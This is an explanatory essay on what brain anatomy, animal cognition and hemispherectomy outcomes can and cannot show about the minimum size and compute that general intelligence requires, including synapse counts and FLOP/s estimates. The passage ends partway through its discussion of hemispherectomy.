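# What Brains and Animal Minds Show About the Minimum Scale of General Intelligence

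## What can a brain show about how large a thinking machine must be?

The minimum scale of general intelligence is the smallest size at which a system can solve many unfamiliar kinds of problem. Nobody knows what it is for machines. Until recently, everything on Earth that reasoned, planned and learned new skills did so with a brain, so people estimate it by counting the parts of brains and applying the numbers to computers. The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between its cells, while *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest artificial networks at between a hundred billion and a trillion adjustable numbers. Some people conclude from these figures that machines are still at least a hundred times too small. Others look at what a crow or a bee can do and conclude that machines passed the necessary size long ago. Both groups infer the size a machine needs from the size of a brain,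 and that inference is too weak to support either conclusion.

### Terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that sums the signals it receives and, if the total is high enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Comparisons with machines usually count synapses rather than neurons because synapses differ in strength and learning can change that strength.

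An artificial neural network is a computer program modeled on this arrangement. Its units add up numbers, and each connection multiplies the number passing through it by a stored value, the connection's strength. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are connection strengths. Training repeats three steps: the network makes a prediction, a formula computes an error score called the loss, and a learning rule adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Language models are networks that learn to predict text. They read it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

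A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the usual rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter for each pass through the network. A model with seven billion parameters therefore uses about 14 billion FLOP per token. "Compute" is the total number of operations, and training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

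General intelligence is harder to define. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, lists perception, learning, memory, reasoning and adaptability among the abilities that make up intelligence. The working definition here, solving many unfamiliar kinds of problem, emphasizes adaptability most. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, doesn't meet this definition because it could only play chess. The definition doesn't specify how many kinds of problem are enough, and this vagueness causes difficulties below.

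### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that the main route to general intelligence is more parameters, data and compute, rather than clever design. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and a broadly similar design. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which the earlier model mostly could not. Gwern also argues from biology, since human brains look much like enlarged primate brains.

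In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, which often appear together. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of training compute, in proportion to C^(−k), where C is compute and k is a constant. They cite early studies that put k between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. At those values, ten times the compute would cut the loss to between 85% and 45% of its former value. The strong version is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

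Only the strong version gives a reason to expect a sharp minimum scale, because a power law is a smooth curve with no point where intelligence starts. For a natural threshold to exist, some ability has to be absent in small systems and present in large ones, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report a serious objection to the best-known examples. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that arithmetic seems to appear suddenly in OpenAI's GPT models if only fully correct answers count, but gradually if near misses earn partial credit, so the jump came from the scoring method. A minimum can still be well defined in that case, but it depends on a pass mark that somebody has to choose, and people who choose different pass marks can easily mistake that difference for a disagreement about brains.

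### What a working example proves

If a brain with S synapses meets a fixed pass mark, then the smallest sufficient size, counted in synapses, is at most S. One working example is therefore enough to establish an upper bound on the minimum.

A lower bound on the minimum is a size below which general intelligence is impossible, and no working example can establish one alone. A bridge that stands with a thousand tonnes of steel shows that a thousand tonnes can be enough, but a better engineer might have needed only two hundred. Similarly, the success of a brain with S synapses does not rule out success with a tenth or a thousandth of S. A smaller animal that met the same standard would lower the upper bound, which is why clever birds and insects are relevant.

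The brain's size gives an upper bound on the minimum scale of intelligence, but people quite often treat it as a lower bound. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building trained networks permanently into materials such as nanostructured glass. One of their reasons for designing for 10^15 parameters or more is what they call the biology counting argument. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and its neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, so human-level intelligence may require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. They call this a reasonable hypothesis and say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models. But the complexity of neurons doesn't show that so many parameters are required. If the brain has S synapses and each is equivalent to k parameters, the upper bound moves from S to k × S. A larger k loosens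 that bound but doesn't turn it into a lower bound.

### Three places to look for a lower bound

**Smaller systems that fail.** Even if every system tried below a certain size has failed, a different system of that size might succeed, because systems fail for many reasons. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked the flexible learning of GPT-3. Gwern's explanation is that it was apparently too small or too shallow, or perhaps hadn't trained for long enough on enough data. Only the first of these reasons is about parameter count. Small models have also improved a great deal since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size, and observes that even small language models manage many tasks that would defeat the cleverest animals. When many designs, all with ample data, get stuck at the same size,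 their failures are evidence of a minimum size, but only for those designs.

**Information that the system must store.** A network can't hold more information than its parameters have room for, so if general intelligence requires a certain body of knowledge, the size of that body sets a lower bound. Of the three arguments, only this one has the form of a proof, but we don't know how much a general problem solver must know. For a rough estimate, suppose a person permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years. They would end up with about 80 billion bits, or ten gigabytes, which would fit into five billion parameters if each held 16 bits, or forty billion if each held two. Both parameter counts are thousands of times smaller than the brain's synapse count. The true requirement could be lower still, because a rule takes less room than a list of its instances (a network that has learned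 to add needn't memorise sums) and because a machine can look facts up in a database. It could be higher if people absorb far more than 100 bits a second.

**Evolutionary trimming.** If a smaller brain could do the same job, natural selection should have favoured it, because brains use so much energy. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the adult human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest. In *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks calculates that the brain uses 20 of the roughly 100 watts the body runs on. A brain the size of the one in *Homo floresiensis*, the "hobbit" of Indonesia, would have needed around 7. Human brains grew even though anyone who could have managed on 7 watts would have had a great advantage in a famine.

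*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this argument against an AI forecast that started from the brain's synapse count and then assumed that a machine could leave out most of the connections. By this reasoning, the brain would already have far fewer connections if leaving them out had no drawback.

The well-supported part of this is that selection seems to shrink brains when energy is short. Heldstab and colleagues cite as examples Bornean orang-utans, which live through long periods of scarce fruit, and the extinct dwarf hippos and cave goats of food-poor islands. They also cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their size than relatives that stay active. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports the same pattern within two groups of rodents, whose mountain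 populations have smaller brains than lowland ones.

But none of these cases shows that the animals kept their abilities. The orang-utans and goats may have become slightly less intelligent because they couldn't sustain larger brains. The argument gives a lower bound only if selection removed everything that could be removed without reducing ability, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that it did.

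Brain size depends on the food supply as well as the difficulty of an animal's problems. Heldstab and colleagues favour the view that nearly every species would benefit from a larger brain and grows the largest it can steadily feed. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* describes such a limit for great apes, whose brains need energy in proportion to their number of neurons and who have limited time each day to eat raw plants. Humans escaped this limit with better food and, on Heldstab and colleagues' account, with help from fathers and other relatives in feeding children. A brain that grew because its owner could feed it may well be larger than solving unfamiliar problems requires, since some extra tissue is also useful for sharper vision or a better memory for faces.

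Hawks gives another reason. A leaner brain might have been possible in principle even if evolution had no path to it, because selection can only modify the brain an animal already has, through intermediate forms that must each survive. He suspects that such a brain would have depended on elaborate teaching that small, short-lived human groups couldn't sustain.

Selection also acts to save energy and growing time in living tissue, not to minimise the number of synapses. A young animal with a few years to learn might benefit from surplus synapses if they let it learn faster from little experience, but a machine with a library to read would not need them. The trimming argument makes it hard to believe that nine tenths of the human brain is idle, but it doesn't come close to giving a number for the smallest possible machine.

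### From brain to machine in four steps

Even the upper bound is measured in synapses, so drawing any conclusion about a machine from it takes four steps, which people usually leave unstated.

1. **Count the parts.** Nobody counts every synapse in a large brain, so the total comes from multiplying estimates. Beren Millidge, in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), starts from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer) and takes the low end because other neurons probably have fewer. That is a tenfold range before anything else has gone wrong.
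2. **Judge the ability.** The brain has to clear the pass mark. For humans this is trivial. For a crow it is the whole dispute, and a generous reading of one clever experiment can move the bound by a factor of a thousand or more.
3. **Convert biological parts into artificial ones.** Most comparisons assume that a synapse does about as much work as a parameter. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* objects that a synapse is an assembly of hundreds of proteins and comes in many varieties, which would be a strange amount of machinery for storing a single number.
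4. **Assume a comparable way of learning.** A brain reached its ability by learning as brains learn. A machine with the same number of parts and a worse learning method might never get there, and one with a better method might need fewer parts.

The last step is the easiest to miss. Zach Stein-Perlman makes it explicit in *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, which deals with the inputs to training rather than size. People reach adult ability within one lifetime, so a lifetime of input looks like the minimum a machine could train on. He notes that this follows only if artificial learning is less efficient than human learning. Evolution's inputs similarly look like an upper bound, provided that engineers can search at least as well as natural selection did and that evolution didn't get lucky.

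### Size, data and method

Parameters and training data can each partly replace the other. A larger network can usually extract more from the same text, and a smaller one can often catch up by training on more. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by the laboratory DeepMind showing diminishing returns to spending compute on either one at the expense of the other. The number of parameters general intelligence needs therefore depends on how much data the system learns from. Humans have very many synapses but learn from very few words, perhaps a hundred million to a billion by adulthood on the estimate in *Hostages*, while large models train on around ten trillion words or tokens. A machine far smaller than a brain might pass the same test as a person after reading more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes, but that wouldn't show that the brain wastes synapses.

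The answer also depends on whether "minimum" means the minimum for any possible method or for today's methods. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the first meaning. His FLOP/s budgets only have to be large enough in principle to perform the tasks, whether or not anyone knows how to train such a system. If compute is unlimited, the minimum for any possible method may be absurdly small. Gwern mentions AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal agent that fits in a few lines but that no real computer could run. A useful minimum must therefore also assume a realistic limit on compute.

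A brain is one working method of producing general intelligence, so the minimum size across all possible methods is no larger than a brain. The minimum for today's methods could be larger, because they may be far less capable per part. The failures of small networks are evidence about today's methods, but only weak evidence about what a better method could do. The two kinds of evidence therefore concern different minimums, although debates about scale often treat them as upper and lower bounds on the same number.

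Today's methods also make it hard to separate the size a network needs to learn from the size it needs once it has learned. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asks why we have to train large models when small ones with the same performance provably exist, and lists several explanations that researchers still debate. The two sizes are hard to separate in a brain too, because an adult goes on thinking with much the same organ that did the learning.

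## How large is the human brain when it is counted as a network?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a reasonable guess for the number of synapses connecting them is somewhat over 100 trillion. Researchers have measured the number of neurons directly, though only in a handful of brains. The synapse count is much less certain.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

The textbook figure for the human brain used to be 100 billion neurons. The mathematician Alain Goriely traced the history of this figure in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024). He found estimates ranging from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and no clear study behind the 100 billion that had become standard by about 1991.

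The modern figure comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Some regions of the brain hold far more neurons per cubic millimetre than others, so a count from one small piece of tissue can't simply be scaled up to the whole brain. The isotropic fractionator avoids this problem by suspending the cell nuclei evenly in liquid. Researchers break up the preserved tissue in a detergent solution, which ruptures the outer membranes of the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, as *All brains are made of this* explains. They shake a known volume of the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then stain the nuclei, count them in small samples under a microscope and scale up to get the total number of cells. To get the number of neurons, they multiply that total by the fraction of nuclei that carry NeuN, a protein found in neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but *Dogs Have the Most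 Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

In 2009 a group led by Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 had an average of 86.1 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these, or 19%, are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Nearly all the others, about 70 billion, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

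Four brains is a very small sample, and Goriely calculates that it puts the average for men between 73 and 99 billion neurons, with 95% confidence. He also found a later study that used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion. Every woman's count was lower than every man's. The women's brains were lighter, but that doesn't clearly explain the difference, because the heavier brains among the five didn't have more neurons. Roberto Lent, whose laboratory produced the second set of counts, still defends the usual number in his reply to Goriely's criticisms of sample size and method, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025).

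The method has some independent support. Stereology, the older approach, leaves the brain's structure intact and counts cells at systematically sampled positions in thin slices. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* applied it to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, in four Danish subjects and concluded that the fractionator gives reliable totals as long as the stain identifies the cells correctly. So the 86 billion figure could easily be off by a fifth, but probably not by a factor of two.

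The number of neurons in the cortex is less certain, and it matters more here because the cortex probably contains most of the brain's synapses. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. Within each study, some people had about twice as many as others.

None of these counts includes glia, the brain's other main type of cell. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) describes the half-century belief that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one. Counts made with the fractionator gave a ratio of less than one glial cell per neuron. Glia also send signals, but mostly over seconds or longer, which is one reason to leave them out of a first estimate of the network's size.

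### From neurons to synapses

No comparable method exists for synapses. They are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. Researchers therefore usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron.

The cortex has 16 billion neurons, which gives it 16 trillion synapses if each neuron has 1,000 and 112 trillion if each has 7,000. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a compilation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cites a journal article that multiplies 7,000 synapses per neuron by 20 billion neurons to get 140 trillion. Textbook figures for the cortex range from 60 trillion to 240 trillion.

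The lower multiplier is probably wrong for the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each and pull the average down. An average of about 1,000 is plausible for the whole brain, but typical cortical neurons have several times as many. AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had made the opposite mistake, multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 100 billion neurons to get 700 trillion. Wikipedia's source had given the 7,000 figure only for neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex.

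In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them, for about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, or more than 2,600 synapses per cell. The cell count includes glia and the cells of blood vessels, so the average per neuron must be higher still. An estimate of 1,000 synapses per neuron is therefore too low, at least for this piece of cortex.

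AI Impacts cites a 1981 measurement that puts the volume of the neocortex at about 1,000 cubic centimetres, or a million cubic millimetres. At the sample's density, that volume would contain 150 trillion synapses. But it is 80% of the whole brain's volume, so it very likely includes white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the cortex, where synapses are scarce. If half of it is white matter, the total falls to 75 trillion. One small sample from one region of one person's brain can't establish the total, but it supports a figure of around 100 trillion much better than 16 trillion.

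The number of synapses outside the cortex is uncertain. AI Impacts estimates the whole brain's total by multiplying the cortical total by between 1.3 and 2.3, which gives 180 to 320 trillion synapses. The lower multiplier assumes that synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, and the higher one assumes they are distributed in proportion to energy use, of which the neocortex accounts for 44%.

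Counting synapses by cell type suggests a smaller addition from outside the cortex. The cerebellum's 70 billion granule cells, with five synapses each, have 350 billion in total. Its roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, with up to 200,000 synapses each, could add at most 3 trillion. The regions outside the cortex and cerebellum have about a billion neurons, which would add 10 trillion synapses even at 10,000 each. On these figures, the cerebellum has four fifths of the brain's neurons but only a few per cent of its synapses, and the whole brain has perhaps 100 to 200 trillion synapses.

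### From synapses to operations per second

A synapse count measures a network's size but not how much work it does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates this work by multiplying the number of synapses by how often a spike arrives at each one and by the number of FLOP a computer would need to reproduce that spike's effect.

| | Low | High |
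|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier estimates assumed. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, and people have often used figures of that order in this calculation. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 analysis by Lennie, who estimated from the energy available to the cortex that each neuron can fire an average of 0.16 times per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains tend to give higher rates, but electrodes pick up active cells more easily than silent ones, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

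The case for one FLOP per spike is that a spike either happens or doesn't, and when it arrives, it changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this change with one addition. The higher figure allows for details that a single addition omits. Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

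The calculation also includes no operations for a synapse while no spike is passing through it. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, however few spikes occurred. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a feature of what the brain does. That seems right, but a computer built for dense arithmetic could need far more computation than his totals.

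Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, partly because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of computation. At body temperature, that minimum limits the brain, which runs on 20 watts, to about 2 × 10^22 such steps per second.

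Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision for any of this. He consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. Some of the experts assumed that a simple model of the neuron was enough unless evidence showed it needed more detail, while others assumed that the full biochemistry mattered unless evidence showed some of it could be left out. Neither side can yet point to a working model of even a very small nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

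These totals are upper bounds, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, suggested that they might also help estimate the minimum. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. If so, the brain's computing power would be near the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and it would be hard to test without knowing the most efficient method.

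### The case for a lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) starts from Carlsmith's calculation and argues that nearly every input should be at or near its low end. He estimates the computing power needed to run, not train, a machine that could do science as well as John von Neumann, after researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer with one of these cards would be enough.

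He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that gave every neuron in the brain as many synapses as a large cortical cell. This objection is sound, and the cell-by-cell count above also supports the smaller figure. He also favours 0.1 spikes per second over 1, and considers one FLOP per spike adequate. These choices give 10^13 FLOP/s, so his bound leaves a tenfold margin.

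Byrnes would cut the number by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to imitate neurons. He compares imitating them to using a laptop to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which would give the right answer but thousands of times more slowly than multiplying them directly. In a later update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to reproduce it perfectly strained a 3,000-megahertz PC, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

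These examples show that faithful simulation can waste an enormous amount of computation, but not how much it would waste for a brain, because people designed the calculator and the console and knew exactly which details they could drop. Byrnes acknowledges that he offers no justification for the factor of 100. Evidence supports his corrections to the synapse count and firing rate, so 10^14 FLOP/s is a plausible estimate, but any much lower figure depends on a guess about an algorithm that nobody has written down.

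Even a correct figure for the brain's FLOP/s would not settle its number of parameters. An ordinary language model uses essentially all its parameters for every token, whereas a synapse that receives 0.1 spikes per second is active once every ten seconds on average. Because the brain uses each connection rarely, it can have hundreds of times as many connections as a language model without doing hundreds of times as much arithmetic.

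### How much information do the synapses hold?

A network also needs storage for what it has learned. Noise limits how precisely a synapse can store a strength, because it makes similar values hard to tell apart. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates he lists range from a quarter of a bit to five bits. 10^14 synapses could hold about 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits each, or about 3 terabytes at a quarter of a bit each.

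Those figures describe capacity, and a brain may use very little of it. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain holds at most about ten gigabytes of learned information, less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reached this figure in two ways, one of which uses the earlier allowance of 100 bits per second over 25 years, an allowance he suspects is too generous.

Byrnes bases his other estimate on GPT-3. He supposes that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores information that a language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3 could shrink to about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains a hundred times as much of this information as any person knows. A person would then store about one gigabyte of it, and if the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about ten gigabytes.

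The 10%, the hundredfold ratio and the uniform density are all guesses, and an error in any of them directly affects the answer. The uniform density looks the most doubtful, since sights, sounds and movements could easily take more space than words. Byrnes replies that artificial networks already recognise speech, interpret images and control robots reasonably well, and he believes each of these networks would compress to less than a gigabyte.

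In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of those books would compress to about 3 gigabytes. The total could be considerably larger, because Peek also memorised telephone directories, which have few patterns and so compress poorly, and he may have remembered how the pages looked. The revision hardly changed Byrnes's conclusion, although 100 gigabytes is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for his gaming computer.

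GPT-3 also gives a rough estimate of how much information a parameter can hold. If its 175 billion parameters do compress to 100 gigabytes, each one carries at most 4.6 bits. At that rate, ten gigabytes of knowledge would need at least 17 billion parameters, and 100 gigabytes would need at least 175 billion. If a parameter holds less useful information than that, both parameter counts would be higher.

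| Assumption about the brain | Information | Parameters at 4.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's original limit on stored knowledge | 10 gigabytes | 17 billion |
| Byrnes's revised limit | 100 gigabytes | 175 billion |
| Every one of 10^14 synapses full, at 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | about 100 trillion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. The first two rows are lower bounds on a machine's size only if general intelligence requires that much stored knowledge, and it clearly doesn't require 9,000 memorised books. Byrnes also gives his figures as upper limits on what a person stores, so the true amount may be smaller.

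### Why a network may need more connections than its knowledge requires

A brain stores and uses information in the same place. A computer can fetch one number from memory and use it in a thousand calculations, but a synapse can't move. Byrnes suggests that if a thousand different calculations in the brain depend on the same piece of knowledge, the brain may need about a thousand synapses to hold copies of it.

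Vision is the clearest case of the brain using a great many synapses for very little distinct information. Each small patch of the primary visual cortex handles a tiny part of the visual field, and each apparently has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, learns one edge detector and applies it across the whole picture. But the visual areas make up only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no explanation as tidy for most of the rest. Some of the surplus synapses may also protect against synapses that fail to transmit and neurons that die.

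A machine can avoid some of this duplication, but it may need more computation to do so. Byrnes reports an objection from Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, so a machine with ten gigabytes of compressed memory might need far more FLOP/s than the brain does. Computers also have to move data from memory to the processor. The RTX 4090 can read about a terabyte per second, so it can read ten gigabytes about a hundred times each second. If a brain-like machine needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the card would take about 100 seconds to read them all once, even if it had enough memory to hold them.

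Byrnes answers Cannell with another comparison, between a human thought and a pass through GPT-3. He assumes that the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, that a tenth of it does roughly what GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, so one thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Running GPT-3 once forwards and once backwards, as in a single step of training, takes about a tenth as much. He argues that if the brain's large storage existed to save computation, the brain should use less computation than GPT-3. This would be a good reply if one pass through GPT-3 accomplished about as much as one human thought, but nobody knows how to measure that, and a tenfold difference is well within the error of the other numbers.

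Learning may be the most important use for the extra capacity. When Byrnes revised his memory estimate, he also conceded that he had blurred the difference between capacity and useful content. He now suggests that most of the cortex's capacity may go to tracking vast numbers of minor hypotheses about the world, almost all of them false, though a few will gather enough support to become beliefs. That would fit a common finding in machine learning, where training a large network and then compressing it usually works better than training a small one from the start. It would also mean that a brain's hundred trillion synapses are better evidence of how much capacity it needs to learn than of how much it ends up knowing.

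## How much brain can a person lack and still reason normally?

Anyone who reasons normally with a small or incomplete brain lowers the upper bound on the minimum scale. The best evidence comes from people who have only one working half of the cerebrum, because doctors know roughly what is missing and psychologists have tested their remaining abilities. Some of them reason normally by most standards, which lowers the bound by a factor of about two. The better-known stories of people who manage with almost no brain are much weaker evidence.

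### Living with one hemisphere

A hemispherectomy is an operation that removes one of the cerebrum's two hemispheres or disconnects it from the rest of the brain. Surgeons do it mostly in children with severe seizures that start on one side of the brain and don't respond to drugs. The disconnecting version, called a hemispherotomy, leaves much of the hemisphere in the skull, but that tissue can no longer influence what the patient does. Both versions leave the cerebellum in place.

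Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six adults who had the operation as children. Each took an intelligence test that scores verbal and perceptual ability separately. The perceptual tasks include arranging blocks to match a pattern. On both scales, the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

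| Hemisphere removed | Cause of the seizures | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Malformed cortex | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

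Rasmussen's encephalitis is a rare disease in which inflammation gradually destroys one hemisphere of the brain. The six participants' verbal scores averaged 105.5, slightly above the general population's average, but their perceptual scores averaged only 85, and every participant scored lower on the perceptual scale than on the verbal one. Still, all six could solve many unfamiliar kinds of problem.

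Kliemann and colleagues chose these people because they were doing well, and Caltech's *Patients Missing One Brain Hemisphere Show Surprisingly Intact Neural Connections* quotes one of the researchers on patients with "optimal outcomes". This selection would be a serious flaw in a study of typical outcomes after the operation, but it matters much less for an upper bound on how much brain normal reasoning requires, because one person who reasons normally is enough to set one.

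The study also measured connections between regions of the remaining hemisphere. When a person lies at rest in a scanner, blood oxygen rises and falls together in regions that belong to the same network. The researchers divided each hemisphere into 200 patches and compared the six patients with 1,482 healthy people. The patients' connections within each network were about as strong as usual, but their connections between networks were stronger, and in four of the six they exceeded those of 95% of the comparison group.

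Kliemann and colleagues suggest that these extra links may help one hemisphere do the work of two. Their own preliminary results suggest otherwise, since the patients with the most cognitive difficulties seemed to have the most unusual links, though six people are too few to settle it. A later study, *Intrinsic Resting State Functional Connectivity in the Isolated and Connected Hemisphere*, found the same basic network pattern in hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected and left in the skull. If a hemisphere that controls nothing can look roughly normal in a scan, we can't learn much from scans about how well a person reasons, and test scores are better evidence.

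### What usually happens

Most patients do considerably worse than Kliemann's six. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) reports on patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. Their IQs depended heavily on the cause of their seizures. The average was 72.8 for the 37 patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, 78.3 for the seven with strokes or malformed blood vessels, and 37.0 for the 27 whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth.

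The operation seems to have caused little of this impairment. Of the 53 patients with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 changed by fewer than 15 points, 11 fell by 15 or more, and eight rose by 15 or more. *Long Term Outcomes of Hemidecortication in Children* reports a similarly stable average IQ of 68 before surgery and 65.9 at follow-up.

The surgeons removed diseased hemispheres, which were causing seizures and may have been contributing little. Stable scores therefore show that a child can lose a badly damaged hemisphere without much further harm, but not what would happen if a healthy child lost a healthy one.

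The low averages are equally hard to interpret. Many of these children had years of seizures, and some probably also had damage in the hemisphere thought to be healthy, as Pulsifer and colleagues suspect of the children with malformed cortex. An average IQ of 73 after the operation therefore doesn't measure what a healthy half of the cortex can do.

*Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) reduced this problem by excluding patients who had major malformations in the remaining hemisphere or whose development was delayed before their seizures began. It also excluded patients who couldn't speak. The full IQ scores of the remaining 35 people still ranged from 42 to 98, all below the population average. The 15 who had lost the right hemisphere averaged 80.9, and the 20 who had lost the left averaged 63.1. These results are preliminary,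 and excluding obvious malformations doesn't remove the effects of long illness, but they make it hard to believe that the second hemisphere is redundant.

A survey of parents had similar results. In *Characterizing Cognitive and Neuropsychological Outcomes Following Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (2023), Granovetter, Robert and colleagues report how parents of 142 patients rated their children's thinking after surgery. The parents rated 17% as average and 2% as above average, and reported mild to significant impairment in nearly all the rest. Parents' ratings are less precise than tests, but a plausible guess is that about a fifth of patients have average or better thinking after the surgery.

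*Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that two patients in its group had finished university and held driving licences, while six (26%) were too impaired to take part in ordinary social life. Because outcomes vary this much, the threshold for "normal" matters. *The Role of Early Immunotherapy in Rasmussen's Encephalitis*, a review of treatments, cites six patients who all recovered a "normal" verbal IQ, but it counts any score above 70 as normal, which includes about 98% of the population.

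Even patients who do well have lasting deficits. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body and processes the opposite side of the visual field, so patients typically have one weak arm and leg and can't see to one side. The most common complaints in Pulsifer and colleagues' interviews were about physical tasks such as riding a bicycle or using scissors. Patients also recognise most words and faces correctly, but fewer than other people do. Those in Paul's research rated their everyday skills as above average, but people who knew them reported impairment, especially in practical matters.

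### Is the remaining half full?

In most people, the left hemisphere handles most language processing, and the right handles more of the processing of shapes and space. Neuropsychologists have described a "crowding effect", in which language moves into the right hemisphere and spatial skills suffer. This suggests that the right hemisphere doesn't have enough unused capacity to take over language without losing some of its own function.

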